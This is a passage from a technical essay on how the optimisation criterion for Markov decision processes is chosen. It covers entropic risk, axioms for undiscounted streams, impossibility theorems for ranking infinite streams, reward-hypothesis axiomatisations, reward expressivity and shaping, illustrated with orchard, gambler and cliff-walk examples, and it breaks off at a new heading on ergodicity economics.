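A more demanding test asks whether one can find the optimal policy by working backwards one step at a time, as *dynamic programming* does. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which criteria pass when the horizon is finite and there is no discounting. They let the method keep track of the whole probability distribution of future reward. Among criteria that vary continuously with that distribution, the only ones it can optimise in every MDP are those equivalent to

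$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E\left[e^{\lambda R}\right],$$

where R is the total reward and λ is a fixed number. Positive values of λ favour risk, negative values avoid it, and as λ approaches 0 the formula becomes the plain expected total.

The proof uses two properties that a criterion must have for the backward method to work. First, if one lottery over totals is better than another, it must remain at least as good when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. This is the independence condition of expected utility theory, and the only continuous criteria that satisfy it are expected values of some utility function. Second, the ranking must stay the same when the same amount is added to every outcome, because the backward method evaluates later choices without using what the decision maker has already earned.

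That second requirement rules out the square-root utility. Suppose a gambler maximises the expected square root of her final total, and is offered either $36 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing. With no earlier winnings she takes the $36, because its square root is 6 and the gamble's expected square root is 5. If she has already won $1,000 she gambles, because the expected square root is 32.39 with the gamble and 32.19 with the $36. Under an exponential utility, the earlier winnings multiply the expected utility of both options by the same factor, e<sup>1000λ</sup>, so her choice stays the same.

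The surviving family is narrow, but its members still rank some options differently. With λ = −0.01, the even chance of $100 is worth about $38, so the gambler takes it over $36. With λ = −0.02, it is worth about $28, and she declines. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the parameter as a measure of risk tolerance. For normally distributed totals, the criterion equals the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, so choosing λ means choosing how much weight to give variance, and neither the process nor the algorithm determines that weight.

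The result also depends on how the modeller describes the process. Marthe and colleagues point out that one can add the reward accumulated so far to the state and then optimise other utilities by recursion, though this takes considerably more computation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses such an addition, called a stock, to handle a broader class of criteria. The square-root gambler can work backwards once her winnings are part of the state. Her criterion then passes a test it failed before, but only because the description changed, since the gambles and their probabilities are the same.

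Marthe and colleagues note that exponential utility loses the required property once a discount factor shrinks later rewards, although a version that changes its utility function at every step still works. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) find that two risk-averse versions of total reward have stationary optimal policies in processes that are certain to end, whereas most discounted versions require policies that depend on the history. They suggest that total reward may be preferable in many risk-averse applications, partly because stationary policies are easier to interpret and deploy.

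Ease of calculation can be a good reason for an engineer with a deadline to use a criterion that ignores past winnings. But it supports the criterion's correctness only if we add the premise that past winnings *ought* not to affect present choices. Some people accept that premise, but a gambler who needs $1,000 by Friday to pay a debt has reason to reject it, and an easier calculation gives her no reason to accept it.

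## Axioms for a decision maker who does not discount

Another way to look for the correct criterion is to start from general principles about what makes one reward stream better than another and work out which criteria satisfy them. Jonsson does this for finite MDPs without discounting, asking whether average overtaking and 1-optimality are the only selective criteria under which optimal policies exist. His theorems make the strongest case that little beyond the transitions and rewards is needed to determine the criterion, because his principles contain no discount factor or other number that someone has to choose.

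### Five axioms

The axioms apply to a ranking of all bounded streams of expected rewards. The notation u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v, u ≻ v means that u is better, and u ∼ v means that they are equally good. The ranking must be transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked, as the overtaking criterion does. The stream u<sub>[n]</sub> is u with every reward after period n replaced by 0, and (c, u) is the stream with a reward of c in the first period, followed by u.

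| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | If u<sub>t</sub> ≥ v<sub>t</sub> for every t and u<sub>t</sub> > v<sub>t</sub> for some t, then u ≻ v | More reward in any period is better if no other period gets worse |
| A2 | If v is u with two entries swapped, then u ∼ v | Swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference |
| A3 | If u<sub>[n]</sub> ≻ v<sub>[n]</sub> for every n from some point on, then u ≽ v | The ranking of endless streams agrees with the ranking of long finite ones |
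| A4 | (c, u) ≽ (c, v) exactly when u ≽ v | A shared first period makes no difference |
| A5 | If u ≽ v, then u + w ≽ v + w for any stream w | Adding the same stream to both sides makes no difference |

Economists call A1 strong Pareto and A2 anonymity, because they often interpret the entries as the welfare of successive generations. A4 comes from Tjalling Koopmans, who used it in his axioms for discounting. Overtaking, average overtaking and 1-optimality satisfy all five axioms, while average reward violates only A1.

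Together, A2 and A5 imply that moving reward one for one between any two periods leaves a stream equally good. For example, the streams (3, 1, 0, 0, …) and (2, 2, 0, 0, …) are equally good. Adding 1 to the second period of each gives (3, 2, 0, 0, …) and (2, 3, 0, 0, …), which are equally good by A2, so the original streams are equally good by A5. Nakamura (2025) proves the general result in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*. With A1 as well, streams that differ in only finitely many periods are ranked by the sum of their differences.

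### Comparing a stream with its own postponement

Jonsson's first theorem shows that if a policy in a finite MDP is optimal among the stationary policies under a ranking that satisfies A1 to A5, it is also average overtaking optimal among them. The theorem does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. For example, overtaking satisfies all five axioms, but the grower has no optimal policy under it when the payment for Late is 1.2. Still, no ranking that satisfies the axioms can make Early optimal at that payment.

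The proof turns a comparison of two streams into a comparison of one stream with its own postponement. Let u be Early's stream, v Late's, and D the sequence of Early's leads, which is 2 − c, −c, 2 − c, −c and so on. The lead changes each year by that year's difference in reward, so

$$u-v=D-(0,D).$$

Under A5 only differences matter, so u ≽ v exactly when D ≽ (0, D). Suppose that Early is at least as good as Late. The argument then runs as follows:

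1. D ≽ (0, D), as just shown.
2. (0, D) ≽ (0, 0, D), because A4 allows us to put a shared 0 in front of both sides.
3. D ≽ (0, 0, D), by transitivity.
4. D repeats every two years, so these last two streams differ only in their first two entries. D has 2 − c and −c there, and the other stream has zeros. The total difference is 2 − 2c, which cannot be negative, so c is at most 1.

The same steps in reverse show that if Late is at least as good as Early, then c is at least 1. At a payment of 1.2, a ranking that satisfies the axioms must either place Late above Early or leave the two orchards unranked.

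When chance is involved, streams may never repeat exactly. But the lead of one stationary policy over another with the same average reward still approaches a repeating pattern, and A3 extends the argument to such cases. If the averages differ, the axioms rank the stream with the higher average first.

The structure of the problem matters in this step, because finitely many states and a stationary policy guarantee that the average lead exists.

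### The price of a delay

The first theorem still allows a ranking that does not compare the orchards. Jonsson closes this gap in two ways. One is to add two axioms, A6 and A7. A6 requires the ranking to compare every pair of streams that stationary policies generate. A7 is a continuity condition. It requires that if u is at least as good as v after any bonus, however small, is added to u's first reward, then u is at least as good as v without the bonus. A ranking that satisfies A1 to A7 must rank these streams by average overtaking. Jonsson acknowledges that he added A6 and A7 out of necessity, not for a normative or economic reason.

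His other route uses the compensation principle, A8, which Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, introduced. If a stream u has a long-run average ū, then

$$(\bar u,u)\sim u .$$

In other words, a payment equal to the average reward exactly makes up for a delay of one period. Early's average reward is 1, and Late is Early postponed by a year with a payment of c. So the two orchards are equally good when c = 1, and by A1, Late is better when c is higher.

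Postponing a stream without compensation can make it worse even for someone who does not discount. For example, postponing 1, 1, 1, … gives 0, 1, 1, …, which is worse by A1. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, makes the same point with 1, 2, 3, …. Postponing this stream gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is also the result of taking one unit away from every period. If a stream ends in zeros, its average is 0 and postponing it makes it no worse, as A2 requires.

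A1, A5 and A8 are enough to characterise average overtaking on the streams that stationary policies generate. The proof is short when two streams u and v have the same average reward. By A5, u ≽ v exactly when D ≽ (0, D). By A8, D is as good as (D̄, D), where D̄ is the average lead. So u ≽ v exactly when (D̄, D) ≽ (0, D), and by A1 this holds exactly when D̄ is at least 0. In the orchard problem, D̄ is 1 − c. A stationary optimal policy always exists under these three axioms, since one exists under average overtaking.

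A2 is not among the three, but A8 also excludes discounting. The stream 1, 0, 0, … has an average of 0, so A8 makes it exactly as good as 0, 1, 0, 0, …. A grower who discounts also has a fair price for a year's delay, which is 1 − γ times Early's discounted value. This price is an average of Early's rewards, weighted towards earlier years, and is about 1.05 when γ = 0.9. The orchard determines the rewards in this average, but the grower's values determine the weights.

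Some economists make the opposite objection, that even an undiscounted criterion is impatient if it prefers 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 0, 1, 0, 1, …. If the grower treated such streams as equal, Early and Late would be equally good at a payment of 0. By A4, a second year's delay would also make no difference, so Early would be as good as 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. But that stream is Early without its first crop, so it is worse by A1. Treating the two alternating streams as equal therefore requires giving up A1 or A4.

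### Dropping an axiom

To show that the first theorem fails without A1, A2, A4 or A5, Jonsson gives a criterion that violates only the axiom in question. Most of them go wrong in the orchard problem:

| Axiom dropped | Jonsson's criterion | A case where it departs from average overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | All streams are equally good | Either orchard is optimal at every c |
| A2 | Discounting with γ = 0.5 | Early is optimal at c = 1.2 |
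| A4 | Overtaking, with running totals checked only in even periods | Late is optimal at c = 0.5 |
| A5 | Overtaking, with every reward cubed | 3, 0, 0, … is better than 2, 2, 0, 0, … |

In even years Early trails Late by c, so the even-period criterion favours Late whenever the payment c is positive. At c = 0 it ranks the orchards equally, but adding the same extra year to the start of both streams breaks the tie, because the old odd years become even ones. Summing the cubes of the payoffs ranks the stream 3, 0 above 2, 2, with totals of 27 and 16. Adding 1 to the second period of each stream reverses the order, because the totals become 28 and 35.

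Jonsson could not find a criterion that shows A3 to be necessary. His ranking that violates only A3 counts u as at least as good as v if, at some date, u's total reward is at least v's and u's reward is never lower than v's after that date. The larger reward alternates between Early and Late, so this ranking does not compare them, but it does not contradict the theorem. The orchard argument above did not use A3, and Jonsson and Voorneveld need A3 only for streams that never settle into exact repetition.

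Jonsson also leaves open whether the theorem holds for policies that depend on time or history. Such policies can produce irregular reward streams even in an MDP with a single state. In an example that Jonsson and Voorneveld adapt from earlier work, the running total of rewards is 0 in periods 1–3, 6–11, 24–47, 120–239 and so on, and 1 in all other periods. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of this stream keeps oscillating between 3/4 and 1, so 1-optimality cannot rank the stream against a single reward of 0.9. Average overtaking cannot rank the two either.

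An MDP with one state and rewards of −1, 0, 0.9 and 1 allows both streams. Earning 1 at every step beats both, so neither is optimal and the example does not refute a wider theorem. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* gives a strong reading of Jonsson's result, stating that the criterion can compare any two streams that arise from finitely many options at each step. The example does contradict this claim, which holds only for stationary policies.

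Jonsson proves an implication in the other direction for processes with any number of states. If a ranking satisfies A1, A5 and a version of A8 that also covers streams without an average, then every average overtaking optimal policy is optimal under that ranking, even when policies may depend on time.

### Values in the axioms

The axioms restrict what the decision maker may prefer, and none of them refers to a state, an action or a transition probability. A2 is the most obvious restriction, since it amounts to setting γ to 1. Ben violates it by discounting the cask's value at 10% a year, but no fact about the cask shows that he is mistaken. A2 is easier to defend between generations, where the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. His argument does not show that it is wrong for a person to prefer to have her own income early.

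A5 also expresses a value. Together with A2, it makes 3 and 1 as good as 2 and 2. If these are the incomes of two generations, many people would prefer the equal division. A defender of A5 can reply that the entries should be utilities that already reflect this preference, but then whoever wrote down the rewards has made the value judgement.

A4 looks more like a consistency requirement. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe it as Koopmans's condition for dynamic consistency, because it keeps later preferences independent of a first period that both streams share. Someone who thinks a lean year is worse after another lean year would still reject it.

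Ranking *expected* rewards, as the three basic criteria do, assumes indifference to risk, so the decision maker must judge whether to accept that assumption before choosing any axioms. Jonsson says that it is inappropriate for risk-averse agents. Replacing rewards with utilities helps only in part. Suppose that a single coin toss decides whether a grower earns 2 every year or nothing ever, while her neighbour tosses a coin each year for 2 or nothing. Both have the expected reward stream 1, 1, 1, …, and if they share a utility function, their expected utilities are also equal every year. No axiom about expected streams can distinguish the two, although only the first grower risks earning nothing for the rest of her life.

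Even A1 has a serious rival in Nakamura's continuity axiom, which requires that if one stream remains at least as good as another under arbitrarily small increases to all of its rewards, it is at least as good without them. This rules out the result under average overtaking, where raising the value of Early's crops from 2 to 2.002 was enough to make Early better, however large the payment for Late.

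To keep both this axiom and a complete ranking, Nakamura weakens A1 so that it requires one stream to rank above another only if its reward is higher in *every* period by at least some fixed amount. A2 stays, and A5 applies only to changes in a single period. A final axiom links infinite streams to finite ones by replacing every reward after period T with the average up to T. For bounded streams that have a long-run average, the only complete ranking that satisfies all these axioms is the ranking by average reward.

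For the same orchards, Jonsson's axioms therefore set the fair payment for Late at 1, while Nakamura's make the grower indifferent at every payment. To choose between the two sets of axioms, she has to decide whether it is worse to ignore a one-off payment of any size or to let a gain of a thousandth per year outweigh any such payment because the gain lasts forever.

### Limits on ranking every stream

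We cannot avoid such choices by giving every stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams, in a way that satisfies the least controversial axioms, A1 and A2. The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function can do this, as Jonsson and Voorneveld report.

The problem arises even if every reward is 0 or 1. Let q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and so on be a list of the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream whose reward in period n is 1 if q<sub>n</sub> is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. By A1, y(r) has a higher number than x(r), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

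If s is larger than r, x(s) pays 1 in infinitely many periods in which x(r) pays 0. We can use A2 to move the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those periods, if it is not in one already, and x(s) is then better than y(r) by A1. So the gaps for r and s do not overlap, and each contains a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result by showing that no numerical function preserves the overtaking ranking.

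One can still score the stationary deterministic policies of a particular finite MDP, because there are finitely many of them and any complete ranking of a finite list can be expressed in numbers.

Weakening A1 can also make a numerical ranking possible. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) require one stream to rank above another whenever it is never worse and is strictly better in all but finitely many periods. They show that a numerical ranking can satisfy this weaker condition and A2 exactly when the set of possible rewards contains no subset ordered like the positive and negative integers, which is true of any finite set.

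The function compares how often the lowest reward occurs in each stream, then the next lowest, and so on, until some reward occurs infinitely often in both. At c = 1.2, both orchards yield a reward of 0 in infinitely many years, so the function assigns them the same number and does not help the grower choose between them.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying A1 and A2 exist if a numerical score is not required. But Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, shows that none of them has an explicit description. Their existence depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many selections have been made without giving a rule for making them.

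The proof uses only streams of zeros and ones. Any infinite set of dates cuts time into blocks. One stream is 1 in the odd-numbered blocks and 0 elsewhere, and a second is 1 in the even-numbered blocks and 0 elsewhere. A complete ranking either places the second stream above the first or does not. Lauwers shows that, for any such set of dates, deleting some of them can change whether it does. Deleting the first date, for example, swaps the two streams except in the first block. The ranking thus divides the infinite sets of dates into two classes, and every infinite set has an infinite subset in the opposite class. Without the axiom of choice, the standard axioms of set theory do not prove that such a division exists.

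Lauwers borrows an image from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared a proof of this kind to learning that a treasure exists without learning where it is. In this case, nobody will ever find the object whose existence is proved.

Lauwers describes a way to complete the ranking using an *ultrafilter*, a consistent rule that counts certain sets of years as "large". For every set of years, either that set or the set of all remaining years must be large. One stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high as the other's in a large set of years. In the orchard example with c = 1.2, Early is better if the set of odd years is large, and Late is better if the set of even years is large.

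A1 and A2 do not favour either choice. Both choices violate A4, because a shared extra year at the start turns odd years into even ones. Ord suggests averaging over all ultrafilters, on the intuition that half of them would count the odd years as large. For the orchards, the average of 2 − c and −c is 1 − c, the same lead that average overtaking gives. Ord leaves open how to define such an average in general.

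## Axioms that lead to discounting and to rewards

Axioms can also support discounting. In a 1960 paper on impatience, Koopmans combined A4, under which a shared first period makes no difference, with the assumption that a continuous utility function ranks all endless streams of consumption. Suppose also that the periods do not interact, so that the utility of a stream x is a sum:

$$u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+u_3(x_3)+\dots$$

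Adding the same first period to two streams delays the rest by one period, so u<sub>2</sub>, u<sub>3</sub>, … must rank the streams exactly as u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, … do. Two such sums rank all streams the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from constants. Each period's utility function is therefore γ times the one before. A constant stream must have finite utility, so γ is below 1.

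Ana and Ben both satisfy these axioms, although Ana's γ is higher than Ben's. The axioms imply that a person has a discount factor, but they do not fix its size.

Koopmans and Jonsson reach different criteria mainly because of continuity. Continuity rules out average overtaking, as does Nakamura's axiom of the same name. Discounting satisfies continuity and A1 but violates A2, the equal treatment of periods.

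Koopmans's streams involve no chance, but most decision processes do. For processes with chance, many computer scientists rely on the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton stated it in 2004 as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number. Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a goal. Several authors treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles and ask which preferences a reward can represent.

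### Preferences between gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard axioms for such preferences in the 1940s:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with a third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
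- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except that you can add a constant or multiply by a positive number.

Independence excludes risk-sensitive criteria that are not expected utilities, so it allows a square-root or exponential utility but not a penalty for variance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses another 0 or 1. Suppose the agent scores a gamble by the mean of its total minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, which scores 1. So an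 agent that first received 1 should choose 0, even though it prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1. This violates Independence, because mixing each of these totals equally with a certain 1 reverses the agent's preference between them.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to a different axiom, about time, and suggest adding past events to the state. This change would let the agent carry out its policy, but its ranking of gambles would still violate Independence.

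### A walk along a cliff

Pitis applies the four axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy, and shows that utilities that look reasonable can be incompatible with any fixed discount factor. In the example, a walker follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths, and can jump to the next path down but never climb back up.

| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| High path forever | 50 |
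| Middle path forever | 0 |
| From the middle, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 |

Suppose one γ applies throughout and each of the three paths is a single state. A step on the middle path turns a walk worth 80 into one worth 70, so its reward must be 70 − 80γ. Likewise, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ) per step, which with discounting totals 10 over an endless walk. So for any fixed γ below 1, walking the middle path forever is worth 10 more than walking the high path forever, but in the table it is worth 50 less.

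Even if nobody chooses which path to start on, a walker on the high path can choose between staying there and jumping to the middle path for good. With a fixed γ, jumping also comes out 10 better than staying on the high path.

Pitis adds three axioms to the original four. The first is that two policies are equally good from a given state if they produce the same process from there. The second, dynamic consistency, is that the ranking of plans for the future is the same just before and just after the agent commits to an action. The third, horizon continuity, is that the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of never switching as n grows.

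Dynamic consistency is the source of the discount factor. Before and after the action, the agent ranks the same future plans by expected utility, and the two rankings agree. By the uniqueness result, one utility function must then be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. The constant is the reward and the multiple is the discount factor:

$$U(s,a\Pi)=r(s,a)+\gamma(s,a)\,E\left[U(s',\Pi)\right],$$

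where aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π, and s′ is the next state. Nothing in the argument makes γ(s, a) the same for every state and action. The cliff utilities satisfy all seven axioms, for example with these values:

| Move | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
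| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

Some discount factors can exceed 1, as long as the far future eventually stops mattering. If a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, a discount factor of 1.2 for that move still gives a finite utility, which is 182.5 if the walker jumps to the low path after slipping.

Fixed discounting goes wrong here only for policies that are not optimal. Pitis proves that, for every γ in [0, 1), some reward function keeps the original optimal policy optimal and preserves its utility from every state. The reward for an action is its utility under optimal play minus γ times the expected utility of the next state. An observer who sees only the walker's best choices and does not know the rewards therefore cannot work out γ.

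### Ignoring the past

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a similar formula with a single extra axiom. They start from preferences between gambles over finite sequences of states and actions. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires that past events do not affect how the agent ranks what may follow. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to all later utility.

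The multiplier need not reflect impatience. The gambler with an exponential utility satisfies memorylessness, since past winnings do not affect her choices. If her utility for a total of R is (e<sup>λR</sup> − 1)/λ, a win of r multiplies all later utility by e<sup>λr</sup>. With λ = −0.01, the multiplier for a $100 win is about 0.37, however soon the next gamble comes. The square-root gambler violates memorylessness unless the state includes her winnings.

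Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards. It requires the ranking to stay the same even when the past changes in only one branch of a gamble, which makes all the multipliers 1. A still stronger axiom makes only the start and end states matter. They consider this axiom suitable for chess but not for gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance.

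### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues cover discounted and undiscounted rewards with one axiom. They define preferences over gambles on finite histories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. Write x·A for the gamble A with one extra transition x in front. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires that, for all gambles A and B and every transition x,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,A .$$

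The fractions are probabilities, and γ(x) lies between 0 and 1. Let A be a $100 prize, B no prize, and x a year of waiting. If γ(x) = 1, the left side is an even chance of the prize after a year or nothing now, and the right side is an even chance of nothing after a year or the prize now. An agent who is indifferent does not care which outcome is delayed. If γ(x) = 0.5, a two-thirds chance of the delayed prize is as good as a one-third chance of the immediate one, so the delay halves the prize's value.

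The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four earlier ones if and only if expected utility represents them with

$$u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

for every history h. The proof is short. Writing the indifference in terms of utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(x) gives

$$u(x\cdot A)+\gamma(x)\,u(B)=u(x\cdot B)+\gamma(x)\,u(A).$$

Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and call the utility of x alone its reward. Without the fifth axiom, one can still define a reward as the amount by which each transition raises utility, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before.

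Bowling and colleagues also prove that additivity is the case in which γ(x) is always 1. Memorylessness corresponds to allowing γ(x) to be any positive number.

### What determines the form of the objective

After the theorem, Bowling and colleagues remark that the form of the objective, such as discounted, total or average reward, "is determined by the preference relation". The remark is about preferences, so it doesn't show that a decision problem comes with its own criterion. Once someone has ranked all gambles over histories, the fifth axiom can hold for only one value of γ(x) at each transition, so they can't choose the discount factor separately. The exception is someone who is indifferent between all histories.

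The environment does not determine that ranking. In this framework, preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. The growers with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 choose different orchards at a payment of 1.2, but both can satisfy the axioms, and the theorem gives neither of them a reason to choose differently.

When γ is 1, even a complete ranking of finite histories does not determine the criterion for an endless process. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, it produces a history at least as good at every length. For the orchards, this is equivalent to overtaking, so a grower with γ = 1 has no optimal policy at a payment of 1.2. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking can be extended in other ways. If the grower averages the leads instead, she should take Late,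 although her preferences between finite histories are the same.

Their rule also differs from average reward. They prove that a policy with a higher average eventually has the larger running total, but the rule can also prefer one of two policies with equal averages, as in Lewis and Puterman's choice between 100 and 1.

### Goals that no reward expresses

A reward can always express the goal of following one particular policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the agent a reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for any other. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) find that for some goals that allow several policies, no reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state makes exactly those policies optimal.

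One of their examples accepts the policies that choose a different action in each of two states. Suppose our grower sprays her trees with copper or sulphur every year and wants to use one in crop years and the other in rest years, but doesn't mind which is which. Crop and rest years alternate whatever she sprays, so a policy's value is the sum of what it earns in crop years and in rest years. The two policies that vary the spray therefore have the same combined value as the two that never change it. If both varied policies are optimal, both unvaried ones must be too.

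Choosing a different γ does not help, because the argument holds for every γ. Bowling and colleagues trace such failures to their fifth axiom, since the best spray for a rest year depends on what the grower does in crop years. But she can add last year's spray to the state and reward a change of spray.

Failures of this kind are common in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

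Average reward also cannot distinguish between some policies that discounted rewards can rank. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such policies, which take the same action infinitely often and any other action at most once.

### Rewards need a rule

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. They take the meaning of a reward to be a preference between policies, and a reward of 7 has such a meaning only together with a rule for combining rewards over time and over possible outcomes. They list discounted reward, average reward and Blackwell optimality as separate "goal languages".

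Reward shaping, one of their examples, shows how closely the numbers depend on the rule. An engineer assigns a number φ(s) to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Under discounting with that γ, the additions cancel except for −φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Take γ = 0.9 for the orchards, let φ be 1 in the crop-year state and 0 elsewhere, and keep the payment at 1.2:

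| | Early | Late | Better orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 1.2, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | |
| Shaped rewards | 2, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, … | 2.1, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, … | |
| Value at γ = 0.9, original or shaped | 10.53 | 10.67 | Late |
| Value at γ = 0.5, original | 2.67 | 2.53 | Early |
| Value at γ = 0.5, shaped | 2.93 | 3.07 | Late |

The two sets of rewards express the same preferences when γ = 0.9 but opposite ones when γ = 0.5. Someone who has the shaped rewards but not the discount factor cannot tell which orchard their author wanted. Treating rewards as part of a problem's structure therefore assumes that whoever wrote them had a criterion in mind.

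### Changing one axiom at a time

Changing the four original axioms gives criteria that differ in more than their discount factor. Suppose the grower must choose how to pick a single harvest. Picking by hand yields 2 and using a long pole yields 2.4, both safely. A machine yields 3 with probability 0.999 and causes a serious accident with probability 0.001. If she values the accident at −197, the machine's expected reward is 2.8.

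| Change to the axioms | Criterion | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Expected reward | Machine |
| Drop Continuity and put safety first | Probability of safety, then expected reward | Pole |
| Limit Independence to chance and add axioms for choice | Expected reward plus a bonus for randomness | Hand 21%, pole 32%, machine 47% |

The second row follows *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), which builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. Hausner showed that without Continuity, an agent may need a list of utilities instead of a single number. The agent compares the first entries of two lists and looks at the next entries only if the first are equal, as when ordering words in a dictionary. Under the paper's Safety First axiom, a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. Continuity would require some mixture of a guaranteed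 3 and an accident to be as good as the pole's 2.4, but no such mixture exists under Safety First.

With memorylessness and discount factors below 1, finite problems of this kind still have an optimal policy that is stationary and does not randomise. A cap on risk can make randomising optimal. If the grower accepts an accident risk of up to 1 in 2,000 and otherwise maximises her yield, she does best by tossing a coin to choose between the machine and the pole. Her preferences then violate Independence, because she ranks the pole above the machine but prefers the coin toss to the pole alone.

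Putting safety strictly first creates a problem similar to the one with bias, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are exactly equal. If using the pole carried a one-in-a-billion risk, the grower would have to pick by hand, however much more the pole yielded. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

The third row comes from Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, which applies Independence to chance events but not to an agent's own random choices. Two other axioms govern those choices. Monotonicity requires better actions to have higher probabilities, and improving an action must not lower the value of having the choice. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference in their values. It also requires an action's probability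 to depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. With three or more actions, the agent must choose action a with a probability proportional to e<sup>βQ(a)</sup>, where Q(a) is the action's value and β is a positive number. The value of having the choice is

$$V=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{\beta Q(a)} .$$

For the grower with β = 1, this is about 3.55, while the expected reward of her random policy is about 2.50. The difference is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, divided by β. Pitis interprets this difference as the value of being able to choose, and says that whether to include it is up to the agent's designer.

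The axiom about irrelevant alternatives is doubtful when some actions are near-copies. In an example by Pitis, a language model has eleven equally good responses, of which ten are paraphrases of each other. It gives one of these ten about 91% of the time, and the eleventh, the only real alternative, about 9%.

Random choice can also conflict with discount factors above 1. In a process with one state, a safe action yields 10 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky one yields −25 with a factor of 2. An agent that does not randomise always takes the safe action, for a total value of 20. For β below about 0.38, the equation for the random agent's value has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this process because repeating the risky action gives later rewards more and more weight.

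None of these axioms determines β. At β = 10 the grower would use the machine about 98% of the time. Multiplying all her rewards by ten while keeping β at 1 would have the same effect, so her choices determine β only if the scale of the rewards is already fixed.

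## The claim that the dynamics select the utility function

A gambler can satisfy the axioms of expected utility by maximising the expected value of her wealth, of its square root or of an exponential function of it. In ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, researchers try to derive the utility function from the structure of the problem. They argue that a person lives through only one history, so she should judge a gamble by how fast her wealth would grow over time. The function to maximise would then depend on the dynamics of wealth, that is, on how successive gains and losses combine.

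### A gamble with a rising mean and a falling median

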